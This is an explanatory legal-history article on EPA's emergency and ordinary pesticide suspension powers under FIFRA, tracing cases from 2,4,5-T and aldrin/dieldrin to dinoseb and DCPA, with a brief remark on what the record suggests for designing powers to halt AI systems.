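# Emergency pesticide suspensions under US law, from 2,4,5-T to dinoseb, and what they suggest for AI halt powers

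## How a pesticide is licensed and how it can be taken off the market

On 28 February 1979 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned several uses of two weedkillers, 2,4,5-T and silvex, with immediate effect and without first holding a hearing. It used an emergency power in the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), the federal pesticide law. Dow Chemical and twenty other plaintiffs sued to have the ban lifted. Six weeks after the ban, in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), Judge James Harvey of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that EPA had never used this power before.

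By August 2024 EPA had used the same power against three more chemicals: the fumigant ethylene dibromide (EDB) and the weedkillers dinoseb and DCPA. Such an order, called an emergency suspension, is a temporary ban that takes effect as soon as it is signed, before any notice or hearing. Normally, a licence holder gets a hearing before losing the licence.

### The licence and the test behind it

With few exceptions, no one may sell a pesticide product in the United States until EPA has registered it. A registration is a licence for a single product rather than a chemical. It permits sale only for listed uses, under listed instructions and precautions, and EPA can also restrict a product to applicators certified by EPA or a state. These limits go on the label. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*, submitted to the Supreme Court in March 1989 in a case about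 dinoseb, explains that a farmer who sprays in a way the label does not allow breaks federal law.

Each licence covers one product, so a single chemical can have hundreds of licences. About 300 registered products contained dinoseb when EPA suspended it in 1986, and EPA (1983) counted 122 containing ethylene dibromide. By 2024, the number containing DCPA had fallen to three, all registered to AMVAC Chemical Corporation.

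The company that holds a registration is the registrant. A user is someone who depends on the product but holds no registration, such as a vegetable grower, a forestry company or a miller who fumigates machinery. The distinction matters because Congress gave registrants most of the rights to contest a ban. A registrant may also decide not to contest one. In a case about the pesticide Mirex, summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *McGill v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979), a federal appeals court held that users could not challenge a cancellation that the only remaining registrant had agreed to.

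A pesticide also reaches people whether or not they want it. In its order against dinoseb, published in the Federal Register (1986), EPA estimated that about 45,000 workers took part in applying the chemical, up to 2,200 of them women. The estimate excluded farmworkers exposed during or after spraying, bystanders, and people who washed contaminated clothes.

To gain and keep a registration, a product has to do its job without causing "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". Congress defined that phrase as "any unreasonable risk to man or the environment". To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, EPA has to consider both the good and the damage that using the product does, to the economy and society as well as to the environment. Because the test weighs risks against benefits, a dangerous product can stay registered if growers would lose a great deal without it, even though a less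 dangerous one can lose its registration if a substitute works about as well.

A pesticide's benefit is only what it adds to the next best option, so the assessment depends heavily on what substitutes growers have. In its order against DCPA (Federal Register, 2024), EPA rated the chemical's benefits as high for growers of bok choy, collards and kale, who have fewer other herbicides to apply before the crop comes up. It rated them low for dry bulb onions because growers could switch. At every stage, the burden of proof stays with whoever wants the product licensed, however long it has been on sale.

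New evidence can change EPA's judgment of whether a pesticide's benefits justify its risks. Ethylene dibromide had been registered since 1948. In December 1980, after a long review, EPA proposed to end several of its uses but keep the largest, soil fumigation, because little of the chemical seemed to reach people that way. It was then found in groundwater in California, Florida, Hawaii and Georgia. EPA valued its use in soil fumigation at $40 million a year, and in September 1983 decided that this benefit no longer justified the risk.

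### Three ways off the market

Cancellation is the permanent way to take a pesticide off the market. EPA issues a notice of intent to cancel, which may let the registrant avoid cancellation by, for example, dropping a use or rewriting the label. In the ethylene dibromide case, the cancellations were to take effect after 30 days if nobody objected. But if the registrant or anyone else the decision would harm asks for a hearing, EPA cannot issue a final order until a formal proceeding on risks and benefits is over, and sale and use continue in the meantime. Colorado asked for a hearing in 1983 over a minor use of ethylene dibromide, killing bark beetles in felled logs, according to *Ethylene Dibromide*, a background paper for Congress (Aidala 1984).

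In 1983, EPA usually estimated that this process would take one to two years. It assumed about 18 months for dinoseb and at least 18 months for DCPA, and EPA (2024) allowed for several years if the registrant contests the action and then appeals. These figures exclude the work before the notice. For ethylene dibromide, EPA opened its formal review in 1977 and issued the notice in 1983.

An ordinary suspension is a temporary ban meant to cover that gap. EPA may order one only if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means, roughly, that the risks of leaving the product on the market during cancellation proceedings would outweigh the benefits. The ban does not take effect immediately, because registrants have five days after receiving the notice to request an expedited hearing, limited to whether there is an imminent hazard. If any of them requests one, the product stays on sale until the hearing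 ends and the EPA Administrator has ruled.

In an expedited hearing, as EPA described it in 1983, the presiding officer has ten days after the evidence to make a recommendation, and the Administrator then has seven days to decide. Gathering the evidence takes longer. EPA assumed the whole process would take about four months for dinoseb, and the plaintiffs in the 1979 case estimated three and a half to four months. Users of a pesticide cannot ask for a hearing. If no registrant asks for one, the suspension takes effect and FIFRA bars the courts from reviewing it.

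An emergency suspension takes effect before any hearing. To issue one, EPA must find both that there is an imminent hazard and that the situation is too urgent even for the expedited hearing. The registrant can still get that hearing by requesting it within five days, but the ban stays in force in the meantime. Delay therefore hurts the registrant, whereas in an ordinary suspension it helps. The registrant can also go straight to a federal district court, as Dow did. As EPA acknowledged in the DCPA order, an emergency suspension lapses after 90 days unless the agency has issued a notice of intent to cancel by then.

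On 30 September 1983, EPA used both the fastest and the slowest of these procedures on ethylene dibromide. It stopped the sale of the chemical for soil fumigation immediately. For stored grain and milling machinery, it only gave notice of cancellation, which meant that a request for a hearing could have kept those uses lawful for another year or two. EPA said it would consider an emergency suspension of those uses too if the hazard became clearer, and it ordered one four months later, when it had new figures on residues in food.

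A fourth kind of order is also called a suspension. EPA has repeatedly suspended pesticides because the registrant failed to submit required studies, according to *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. These suspensions have their own standard and do not lead to cancellation proceedings. EPA suspended DCPA this way in August 2023 and lifted the suspension that November, nine months before the emergency order.

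### What happens to stock already sold

Any of these orders raises the question of what to do with existing stocks, meaning product already made, sold or stored when the order is issued. A ban on sale does not stop a farmer from using a drum bought last month.

EPA has not always treated existing stocks the same way. Its 1983 order against ethylene dibromide (EDB) ended sale and distribution for soil fumigation but let growers use up what they had, according to *EDB and the Agriculture Community* (Zinn, 1984), another background paper for Congress. The second EDB order, on grain and milling machinery, also stopped use. With dinoseb, EPA banned all use, though distributors could take the product back for safe disposal or to support a compensation claim. It did much the same with DCPA, allowing existing stocks to be moved only to return them to the registrant. AMVAC had told EPA in April 2024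 that it had stopped selling its one remaining DCPA weedkiller, so a ban on sale alone would have changed little in the short run. EPA was worried that growers still had stocks and that it had no means to hold AMVAC to its promise.

### The emergency suspensions, 1979 to 2024

EPA issued six emergency suspensions in these years, against five chemicals. The dates below are when EPA issued or announced each order. The orders were published later, by a day for DCPA and by about two weeks for 2,4,5-T, which is one reason lists of them disagree. The National Agricultural Library lists the 2,4,5-T order as Johnson (1979), *Decision and Emergency Order Suspending Registrations*.

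| Date | Substance | Uses covered | Harm feared | Challenged in court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 1979 | 2,4,5-T | Forestry, rights-of-way, pasture | Miscarriage | Yes. The court refused to lift the ban |
| 28 February 1979 | Silvex | The same, plus home and garden, water weeds and ditch banks, commercial and ornamental turf | Miscarriage | Yes, in the same suit |
| 30 September 1983 | Ethylene dibromide | Soil fumigation | Cancer, genetic damage and reproductive disorders, through groundwater | No appeal to EPA by March 1984, according to Aidala; no suit known |
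| 3 February 1984 | Ethylene dibromide | Stored grain, milling machinery | The same, through residues in food | As above |
| 7 October 1986 | Dinoseb | All | Birth defects, male infertility, acute poisoning | Yes. Growers sued in 1987 and won in part |
| 6 August 2024 | DCPA | All | Disrupted thyroid hormones in the fetus, with lasting harm to the brain | Crowell & Moring reported no suit two weeks later |

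The table does not cover 2025 or 2026.

The two 1979 orders, on 2,4,5-T and silvex, are separate documents. The silvex order covered more uses because people also used silvex around the house. Neither was a complete ban. Farmers could still spray 2,4,5-T on rangeland and rice, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Hearings begin on 2,4,5-T ban* (1979).

The order of February 1984 was a new emergency order, covering different uses and based on different evidence from the one before. Lists often omit it, perhaps because it looks like a continuation of the earlier order. It is unclear when it took effect. Zinn gives a date in early March, a month after the announcement, which is hard to reconcile with a power meant for immediate action. Aidala, writing for the same research service in the same weeks, mentions no delay.

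The last emergency suspension before DCPA was dinoseb's in October 1986, although some news reports in 2024 named the September 1983 order. Those reports also missed the second ethylene dibromide order. In 2024 EPA described the DCPA suspension as the first such action "in almost 40 years", which fits the dinoseb order, issued not quite 38 years earlier, better than the 1983 order, issued almost 41 years earlier.

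Harm to pregnancy was the main ground for four of the six orders (see the second-to-last column), and reproductive disorders were among the concerns in the other two. This is probably not a coincidence. An emergency order has to be based on harm that could occur during the few months a suspension hearing takes, and a few more months of exposure to a chemical that causes cancer over decades may add little to a person's risk. EPA thought the added risk from ethylene dibromide would be extremely small while the chemical cleared the food supply. But EPA's scientists believed that a single exposure to dinoseb could irreversibly damage a fetus at a stage when the woman might not yet know she was pregnant.

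People drafting powers to halt AI systems must answer much the same questions: who may stop an activity before a hearing, on what evidence, for how long, and what happens to copies already in use. They can study FIFRA as an example of such a power that an agency has used against companies and courts have then reviewed, though the record is limited to six orders in 45 years.

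## Two findings: imminent hazard and emergency

Both kinds of suspension require a finding of imminent hazard, and an emergency suspension also requires a finding of emergency. Congress defined "imminent hazard" but left EPA and the courts to work out what "emergency" means.

The rules are in section 6(c) of FIFRA, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*. It has four paragraphs:

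- Paragraph (1) covers ordinary suspension. EPA may suspend a registration when this is "necessary to prevent an imminent hazard during the time required for cancellation". It must first notify the registrant and give its findings.
- Paragraph (2) sets the timetable for the expedited hearing.
- Paragraph (3) covers emergency suspension. EPA may suspend before notifying the registrant if "an emergency exists that does not permit the Administrator to hold a hearing" first.
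- Paragraph (4) covers review by the courts, the subject of a later section.

Confusingly, the word "immediately" appears in paragraph (1), which covers the suspension that must wait for a hearing, but not in paragraph (3). In paragraph (1), it can only mean without waiting for the cancellation to finish.

### How a slow harm can be imminent

Under FIFRA, an imminent hazard exists when leaving a pesticide in use "during the time required for cancellation proceedings" would probably cause unreasonable adverse effects. An unreasonable threat to the survival of an endangered species also qualifies. The harm does not have to be about to strike, as the everyday meaning of "imminent" would require. EPA compares the pesticide's risks with its benefits, as it does when it grants a licence, but only over the time cancellation would take.

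The courts had reached a similar view before Congress wrote that definition. In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund asked EPA to suspend two related insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin. EPA began cancellation proceedings but refused to suspend them, reasoning that most of the insecticide went into the ground, that use was falling, and that the safety concerns came mainly from theoretical data. The group sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington decided the case in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), in an opinion by Judge Leventhal.

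The court warned against reducing imminent hazard to "a concept of crisis". Leventhal wrote that it was enough to show a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced during the year or two" that the process would realistically take. The court sent the matter back for further consideration because EPA had said almost nothing about the insecticides' benefits, but it did not overturn EPA's refusal.

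As the same court applied that standard, the exposure has to fall within the year or two, but the illness can come later. A literal reading would exclude most cancer risks, because a tumour caused by this year's exposure may not appear for decades. EPA changed its mind and suspended aldrin and dieldrin in October 1974, mainly because they had caused cancer in five strains of mice. Shell, the only US manufacturer, challenged the order, and the court upheld it in a second *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), also by Leventhal. Surveys had found dieldrin in more than 96% of the human fat samples tested in each year from 1970 to 1972. EPA had taken much the same position as the court in 1971, when it said it could declare an imminent hazard "at any point in a chain of events" that might end in harm.

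EPA changed its mind partly because the cancellation hearing was taking longer than expected. EPA had given notice of cancellation in March 1971, but the hearing did not begin until August 1973 and was still going a year later. Meanwhile, Shell was threatening to start production for the 1975 season. Oddly, a slower cancellation process may make it easier for EPA to show an imminent hazard, because harm counts over a longer period. The benefits of continued use also build up over that period, which partly offsets this effect.

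The harm has to be likely, but EPA does not have to prove it conclusively. This was the main dispute in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977), the Environmental Law Reporter's reprint of a November 1976 decision on the insecticides heptachlor and chlordane. The judge who ran EPA's hearing had recommended against suspension because he could not find that the chemicals "conclusively" caused cancer in laboratory animals. The EPA Administrator overruled him, and the appeals court agreed that the judge's test was too strict. Velsicol, the only manufacturer, argued that EPA should have to prove the hazard before taking a step as drastic as suspension. The court replied that requiring such proof would defeat the purpose of acting while fuller evidence was still coming in.

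### What counts as an emergency

When Dow challenged the 1979 suspensions, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found no definition of "emergency" in FIFRA, its legislative history, EPA's regulations or earlier cases. EPA had supplied its own in the 2,4,5-T order, defining an emergency as a threat so immediate that continued use would probably cause unreasonable adverse effects during the suspension hearing.

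Judge Harvey accepted most of this but refined it. He took Leventhal's standard for an imminent hazard and replaced "the year or two" with "the three or four months" that a suspension hearing would realistically take. An emergency then means a substantial likelihood of serious harm within those months. He also listed five factors for applying the test, which a later section covers.

He justified the shorter period by comparing FIFRA's three procedures with three kinds of court order:

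| Court order | What it does | FIFRA equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Prevents irreparable harm until the court can hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction | Emergency suspension |
| Preliminary injunction | Stops the conduct while the case is being decided | Ordinary suspension |
| Permanent injunction | Stops the conduct for good | Cancellation |

Leventhal had already written in 1972, under the older pesticide law, that suspension was more like a contested preliminary injunction than a restraining order, because EPA would not ordinarily have to decide in hours or days. Harvey extended the comparison by treating emergency suspension as the equivalent of a restraining order.

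The comparison works well for timing but less well for who decides. A judge who grants a restraining order is independent of the party asking for it, whereas EPA both argues for an emergency suspension and orders it. The agency does have some internal separation. In the DCPA order, published in the Federal Register, EPA barred the officials who would decide the case from privately discussing its merits with the staff who would argue it. But the deciding officials included the Administrator, who had signed the emergency order.

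The burden of proof also differs. A party seeking an injunction normally has to persuade the judge. In an expedited hearing, EPA must first present a case for suspension, but the registrant bears the burden of persuasion, as elsewhere in FIFRA, according to the *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

In 2024, EPA described an emergency finding as "even more preliminary" than a finding of imminent hazard. The harm has to be more immediate, but EPA can act on a less complete assessment of the evidence. This makes sense if the order lasts only until it can be tested at a hearing, but it is harder to defend if no hearing takes place, because the ban can then continue until the cancellation proceeding ends.

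### An invented pesticide on both clocks

Suppose growers use a weedkiller only from April to June. Each month of spraying causes an expected $4 million of harm to health and saves growers $3 million. For simplicity, assume all the harm occurs in the month of spraying. EPA expects cancellation to take 18 months and a suspension hearing to take four, as it did for DCPA.

The result depends on when EPA starts:

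| EPA starts on | Period that counts | Months of spraying | Harm | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Cancellation, 18 months | 3 | $12 million | $9 million | Imminent hazard |
| 1 October | Suspension hearing, 4 months | 0 | $0 | $0 | No emergency |
| 1 March | Cancellation, 18 months | 6 | $24 million | $18 million | Imminent hazard |
| 1 March | Suspension hearing, 4 months | 3 | $12 million | $9 million | Emergency, if the harm is serious enough |

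If EPA started in October, the weedkiller would meet the test for an imminent hazard but not the one for an emergency. An ordinary suspension would be in force by the end of January, two months before anyone sprayed, so an emergency order would prevent no additional harm and would deprive the registrant of a hearing beforehand. If EPA started in March, the hearing would last until the end of June, when the season is over. Waiting for the hearing to end would cause $3 million more in harm than it preserved in benefits.

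The weedkiller is equally dangerous in both cases, and only the timing differs. EPA issued the 1979 orders at a similar point, on 28 February, just before the March spraying season.

Now suppose growers use the product all year, with the same harm and benefit each month. Over 18 months the harm is $72 million and the benefit $54 million. Over four months the figures are $16 million and $12 million. The harm exceeds the benefit by a third in both periods, so a comparison of risks and benefits alone would turn every such imminent hazard into an emergency. In 1979 EPA defined an emergency by that comparison. The court's test also requires that serious harm be substantially likely within the few months of the hearing. In its DCPA order, EPA quoted the court's test and then gave its own, under which the threat must be "sufficiently serious and immediate" for the risks to outweigh the benefits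 during the hearing. Whether such a hazard counts as an emergency therefore depends heavily on how much harm EPA regards as serious.

EPA rarely has figures this neat. For DCPA, it expressed some benefits in dollars per acre, but it measured the risk by comparing people's estimated exposure with doses given to rats. The two have no common unit, so the agency had to judge which was greater.

### The two procedures side by side

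The procedures use the same hearing, but they put it at different points:

| Step | Ordinary suspension | Emergency suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Start | EPA notifies the registrant that it intends to suspend | EPA issues the order, then notifies the registrant |
| Notice of intent to cancel | Must come before the suspension order or with it | May follow the order by up to 90 days |
| Request for a hearing | Within five days of receiving EPA's notice | Same |
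| Opening of the hearing | Within five days of the request, unless both sides agree to a later date | Same |
| Who may take part | EPA and registrants; others may apply to join | EPA and registrants; others may only file written arguments |
| Question at the hearing | Is there an imminent hazard? | Same |
| Recommendation | Within 10 days of the end of the evidence | Same |
| Final order | Within seven days after that | Same |
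| Status during the hearing | The product stays on sale | The ban stays in force |
| If no registrant requests a hearing | The suspension takes effect | The ban continues while cancellation is decided |

A registrant that requests a hearing must file its objections to EPA's findings with the request. EPA warned AMVAC in the DCPA order that a request without specific objections and supporting facts would be invalid.

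According to the eCFR, the parties have four days after the evidence closes to propose findings. The presiding officer must show them a draft recommendation by day eight and submit the recommendation by day ten, and the parties can object to it until day 12. The officer cannot decide the case. The regulations give that job to the Environmental Appeals Board, an internal EPA body, although FIFRA gives it to the Administrator.

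People other than registrants have a much smaller role after an emergency order. In an ordinary suspension, growers can apply to join the hearing if they have evidence that would substantially help settle whether there is an imminent hazard, such as evidence that no substitute works on their crop. After an emergency order, when the ban is already affecting them, they can submit written arguments but cannot take part in the hearing.

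The hearing deals only with imminent hazard, so it does not test the emergency finding. If a registrant accepts that the product may be dangerous over 18 months but disputes that EPA had to act before a hearing, it has to take that argument to court.

If no registrant asks for a hearing, an emergency order stays in effect until EPA finishes cancellation, unless a court intervenes. EPA does not have to replace it with a final order. Kozinski (1988) held this in *Love v. Thomas*, an appeals court decision about dinoseb. A ban designed for a few months can therefore last for years without an expedited hearing.

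### How long the hearing takes

The deadlines in paragraph (2) add up to 27 days. Congress set no time limit for hearing evidence, and most of the variation in total time comes from that stage.

The aldrin and dieldrin hearing was fairly quick. EPA gave notice on 2 August 1974, took evidence from 14 August to 12 September, and issued its order on 1 October, 60 days after the notice. The heptachlor and chlordane proceeding took 148 days. EPA gave notice on 29 July 1975, the hearing ran from 12 August until the record closed on 4 December, and EPA issued its order on 24 December.

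Harvey's "three or four months" falls between these two cases. Kozinski estimated more loosely that a hearing might take a month or more. A longer estimate brings more harm within the definition of an emergency. Suppose EPA gave notice about the hypothetical weedkiller in mid-December. At the pace of the aldrin case, an ordinary suspension would come in mid-February, well before spraying began. At the pace of the heptachlor case, it would come in mid-May, halfway through the season. EPA has to predict how long the hearing will take before it knows how much evidence the registrant will bring.

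### The 90-day limit

Until 1996, EPA could order a suspension, even in an emergency, only if it had already issued a notice of intent to cancel or issued one at the same time. Congress changed this in the *Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, enacted on 3 August, which lets EPA issue the emergency order first. The same amendment added the 90-day limit. Of the six emergency suspensions, only the one against DCPA came after this change.

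The amendment lets EPA stop a pesticide before preparing the case for a permanent ban, but prevents it from leaving the emergency order in place without ever making that case. The 90-day deadline applies only to issuing the cancellation notice. Once EPA has issued it, the emergency suspension can continue well past the deadline while the cancellation goes ahead.

Ninety days would be tight if EPA had to follow the normal steps before issuing a cancellation notice. It usually has to send the Secretary of Agriculture a draft and an analysis of the effect on farming and food prices at least 60 days in advance, and submit the proposal to a scientific advisory panel. The U.S. Code lets EPA waive both steps when suspension is necessary to prevent an imminent hazard to human health, as it did for DCPA. The waiver does not cover a pesticide that threatens only wildlife. Consulting the Secretary could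 then take up most of the 90 days, although the two agencies can agree to shorten the consultation.

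## Why Congress split the suspension power in 1972

From 1964 to 1972, FIFRA allowed only one kind of suspension. The Secretary of Agriculture, who administered the law until EPA took over in 1970, could suspend a registration immediately after finding an "imminent hazard to the public", and the registrant got a hearing afterwards. The order took effect as fast as today's emergency suspension, but the Secretary did not have to find an emergency.

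Congress split the suspension power after two lawsuits exposed problems with it. In one, a manufacturer complained that the Department of Agriculture had banned its products overnight on thin evidence. In the other, environmental groups complained that the department would not suspend DDT.

### The mercury telegram

Before 1964 the Secretary could not keep an unsafe pesticide off the market. If a company insisted, he had to register the product "under protest" and report the violation to a federal prosecutor while sales went on. Congress ended that system in 1964 and added the suspension power. It took the power from a 1962 drug law, according to Sandler's law journal note *Non-Reviewability of Emergency Suspension Powers* (1971). The Senate report on the drug law described an imminent hazard as one that "cannot be permitted to continue while a hearing is being held", which is close to what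 FIFRA now calls an emergency.

In 1969 a hog farmer in Alamogordo, New Mexico, fed his animals waste grain contaminated with a mercury fungicide. His family ate one of the hogs between September and December, even after the others had died or gone blind. Three of the children suffered permanent nervous system damage, and two were still in a coma the following March.

A national television news programme covered the case on the evening of 17 February 1970. The next day Harry Hays, who ran the department's pesticide division, sent a telegram to Nor-Am Agricultural Products suspending its 17 Panogen products. For more than 20 years, farmers had used these mercury compounds to protect seed from fungus. The order stopped new shipments but did not require a recall of products that customers already had.

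Hays later admitted in court that he had assumed, without evidence, that the Alamogordo grain contained Panogen. He was probably right, since a health report nine days after the telegram found that the granary had used no other fungicide for over a year. But his letter to Nor-Am had also mentioned incidents in Oregon, California and Texas. Panogen had not been involved in the Oregon incident, and the department's file contained only a newspaper clipping about poisoned birds for California and nothing on Texas.

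The case for a ban was stronger than this suggests. Mercury of this kind builds up in the brain, doctors had no effective antidote, and inspectors had repeatedly found treated seed in grain meant for food, so warning labels were not working. But Hays had little reason to think that someone else would be poisoned before the department could hold a hearing.

### Could the manufacturer go straight to court?

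Nor-Am requested an expedited hearing on 27 March 1970 but sued on 9 April without waiting for it. A district court blocked the suspension as arbitrary, and a Seventh Circuit panel agreed, two to one. In November the full Seventh Circuit overturned both rulings in *Nor-Am Agricultural Products, Inc. v. Hardin* (1970).

Judge Cummings, writing for the majority, held that Nor-Am had to complete the department's process before going to court. A suspension was provisional, and Congress had provided for review only of final orders, by an appeals court working from a hearing record. If a district judge could step in earlier, every suspended manufacturer would call its suspension arbitrary and ask a judge to block it. Cummings also thought public health outweighed Nor-Am's profits. Even losses the company could never recover were "an expense of the litigation itself". The court expressed no view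 on whether Panogen was dangerous.

Judge Pell, dissenting, argued that this left the most important finding untested. The later hearing would decide whether Panogen was hazardous, but not whether the hazard had been so imminent that the department could act before holding it. If Nor-Am won, it would get its registrations back but not its lost sales, and Sandler thought it probably could not sue the government for them.

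The expedited hearing was also slow. The department did not answer Nor-Am's objections until 22 May, and the first preliminary meeting took place in July, more than four months after the telegram. The Seventh Circuit noted that the lawsuit had interrupted the process. But Cummings's argument depended on the hearing being a real remedy, and a seasonal product can lose a year's sales in four months.

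### The refusal to suspend DDT

In October 1969 the Environmental Defense Fund and other groups asked the Secretary to cancel every registration for DDT and to suspend them all in the meantime. He began cancelling a few uses but did not respond to the request for suspension. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) treated his silence as a refusal and told him to explain it. The court reviewed his explanation in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971).

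The Secretary had found that large doses of DDT caused cancer in test animals and that it was toxic to some birds, bees and fish. He wanted to reduce its use gradually while studying which uses were essential. Chief Judge Bazelon held that he could not make that choice in private. Once the Secretary saw a substantial question about a pesticide's safety, he had to issue cancellation notices, so that the arguments for keeping it would be made at a public hearing.

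The court was more deferential on suspension. It accepted the Secretary's estimate of how likely harm was, but he had never explained how much risk would amount to an imminent hazard. Bazelon therefore sent the question back with instructions to identify the relevant factors and relate the evidence to them.

The government had relied on *Nor-Am* to argue that courts could not review the refusal. Bazelon disagreed with much of that decision. Like Pell, he pointed out that the later proceedings would never return to the question of imminence, and he added that courts had always treated financial loss as sufficient grounds for review. But the case involved only a refusal, so he did not decide when a manufacturer could challenge a suspension. Environmental groups could now take a refusal to court in Washington, while a manufacturer in the Seventh Circuit had to wait until its hearing ended.

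The D.C. Circuit also accepted the Secretary's view that a hazard can be imminent even if its effects will not appear for many years. For such slow harms, officials under the old law had to either ban the product immediately or leave it on sale throughout the cancellation process.

### What the two Senate committees wanted

That process was slow. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Federal environmental pesticide control act of 1972* (1972), a report dated 19 July, gave examples that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later quoted in the 2,4,5-T case. The report put the time taken to cancel most uses of DDT at 15 months, though the dates it gave are more than 16 months apart. It listed two and a half years for the weedkiller amitrole, 14 months for a mercury algicide, and 13 months for Mirex. Public hearings on 2,4,5-T had not begun more than two years after the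 first notice. The committee called such delays "needless".

The Senate Committee on Agriculture and Forestry handled the bill first. Its report, *Pesticide control* (1972), came out on 7 June, and the bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce the same day. Senator Philip Hart opened hearings there a week later. He said that the House bill had several weaknesses and that the Agriculture Committee had adopted only some of the amendments he and Senator Gaylord Nelson wanted (Senate Committee on Commerce, *Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1971*, 1972).

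It is hard to tell how far the committees disagreed about suspension. The Agriculture Committee's bill already had a separate heading for an emergency order, so the Commerce Committee did not invent the split. But the two reports differ in emphasis. The Agriculture Committee wrote that hearings were meant to give the Administrator "a record of competent scientific evidence", while the Commerce Committee wrote that its amendment would let EPA suspend without a hearing, or after an expedited one "if more information needs to be gathered". Read literally, this would have let EPA decide whether it needed a hearing.

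Congress did not go that far. The *Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972*, passed in October, gave registrants a right to a hearing before suspension, except in an emergency. If EPA issued an order without a hearing, the registrant could immediately challenge it in a district court. The court can decide only whether the order was arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion, or whether EPA failed to follow the required procedures.

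The definition of imminent hazard also changed, from "substantial" adverse effects in the Agriculture Committee's bill to "unreasonable" ones in the Act. Senator James Allen, who had reported the committee's bill, told the Senate in September that he and Hart were joint sponsors of most of the pending amendments. This suggests that the two sides had largely settled their differences.

The Act reversed the result in *Nor-Am* by allowing immediate court review. Large's law review article *The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972* (1973) called this review a boon to manufacturers, who might otherwise lose sales and goodwill while they waited. Immediate review also partly answers Pell, because a court can now test whether EPA was right to act first.

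In exchange, manufacturers lost the right to insist that a dispute go to a committee of scientists as well as a hearing. In cancellation cases, the Act let the hearing examiner decide whether to consult a committee, which Large thought a dubious way to save time. The Act also let EPA stop sales within a state and the use of stock that people already had, whereas the old law had stopped only sales across state lines.

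### When the government may act first

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process of law, which normally means a hearing beforehand. But the Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act first if delay would be dangerous, provided the owner gets a prompt hearing afterwards.

In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten. The Court ruled that they did not have to hold a hearing first. The owner could sue afterwards, and if the food turned out to be sound, the officials would be liable for it.

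*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) concerned a food supplement. Federal law allowed several seizures of a misbranded product at once if officials had probable cause to believe, for example, that it was dangerous to health. The distributor argued that it was entitled to a hearing on probable cause before the seizures. The Supreme Court disagreed because the distributor would get a hearing in the seizure cases before any final decision.

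Cummings relied heavily on *Ewing* in *Nor-Am*, even substituting the word "suspension" in a long quotation about seizures. Pell replied that the comparison left out an important protection. A seizure required the Attorney General to file a lawsuit, so a second official had to agree and the company was in court from the start, whereas Hays could order a suspension by telegram alone.

The 1972 Act is consistent with the Supreme Court's later reasoning in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). Congress had let federal officials shut down a strip mine at once if it broke the law and threatened public safety or imminent environmental harm. The Court upheld this power, noting that the law set standards for using it and required officials to answer a mine operator's request for temporary relief within five days.

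These cases suggest that Congress could probably have kept an immediate suspension power for urgent dangers without adding a hearing beforehand. The argument for acting before a hearing is weaker for slow hazards, where a few months' delay does little harm, and the 1972 Act requires the hearing first in those cases. When the hearing comes after the suspension, it should be prompt, because a pesticide company that wins may have no claim for damages like the one in the poultry case and can gain little from a late hearing.

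### The ordinary suspension in practice

EPA soon used the new procedure twice, both times because of concerns about cancer. It suspended aldrin and dieldrin in 1974, 60 days after giving notice, and most uses of heptachlor and chlordane in 1975, 148 days after giving notice.

The first suspension hearing was quick partly because a long cancellation hearing was already under way. Herbert Perlman, EPA's chief administrative law judge, had spent a year hearing evidence on whether to cancel aldrin and dieldrin, and he brought nearly 11,000 pages of that transcript into the suspension case. Shell objected that it had only weeks to answer evidence EPA had prepared at leisure. Leventhal, writing for the appeals court, was unsympathetic because Shell had already called 125 witnesses in the cancellation case and had used only eight and a half of its 12 days at the suspension hearing.

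Perlman agreed with EPA on 20 September 1974, in a 109-page decision described in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Aldrin/Dieldrin Suspension Upheld* (1974). The hearing tested the insecticides' benefits, though it did not change EPA's position. Citrus growers, for instance, used them on less than 5% of their acreage, often without knowing whether the pest was present. Earlier treatments would still protect pineapple and cranberry growers.

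Shell also argued that farmers would switch to heptachlor, which was just as likely to cause cancer. Leventhal answered that EPA did not have to address every danger at once, and that the extra heptachlor available for corn in 1975, about 1.5 million pounds, was too little to replace 7.6 million pounds of aldrin. EPA moved to suspend heptachlor and chlordane that July.

The headline of EPA's press release, *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk*, was premature. Velsicol asked for a hearing, so Administrator Russell Train could not order a stop until December. Even then, he let production for corn, the main farm use, continue until August 1976. The Agriculture Department had estimated that losing all four chemicals would reduce the corn crop by at most 0.4%, yet its Secretary, Earl Butz, went to court to keep chlordane in use.

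A company that expects a ban has a reason to produce as much as it can while the hearing lasts. EPA's orders reduced that incentive by exempting only stocks made before the notice, so anything made during the hearing could become unsaleable. In both cases, the appeals court told EPA to reconsider the exemption for the older stock.

### The judge recommends, the Administrator decides

Perlman was also the judge Train overruled in the heptachlor case. Train accepted his findings of fact but not his standard of proof. Perlman had acknowledged that Train could reach the opposite conclusion on the same evidence. They had differed over aldrin too, though less sharply. Perlman would not find conclusively that dieldrin caused cancer in rats, while Train saw a "strong probability" that it did and used that finding to support the evidence from mice. Leventhal regarded this as a policy disagreement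 for the Administrator to settle.

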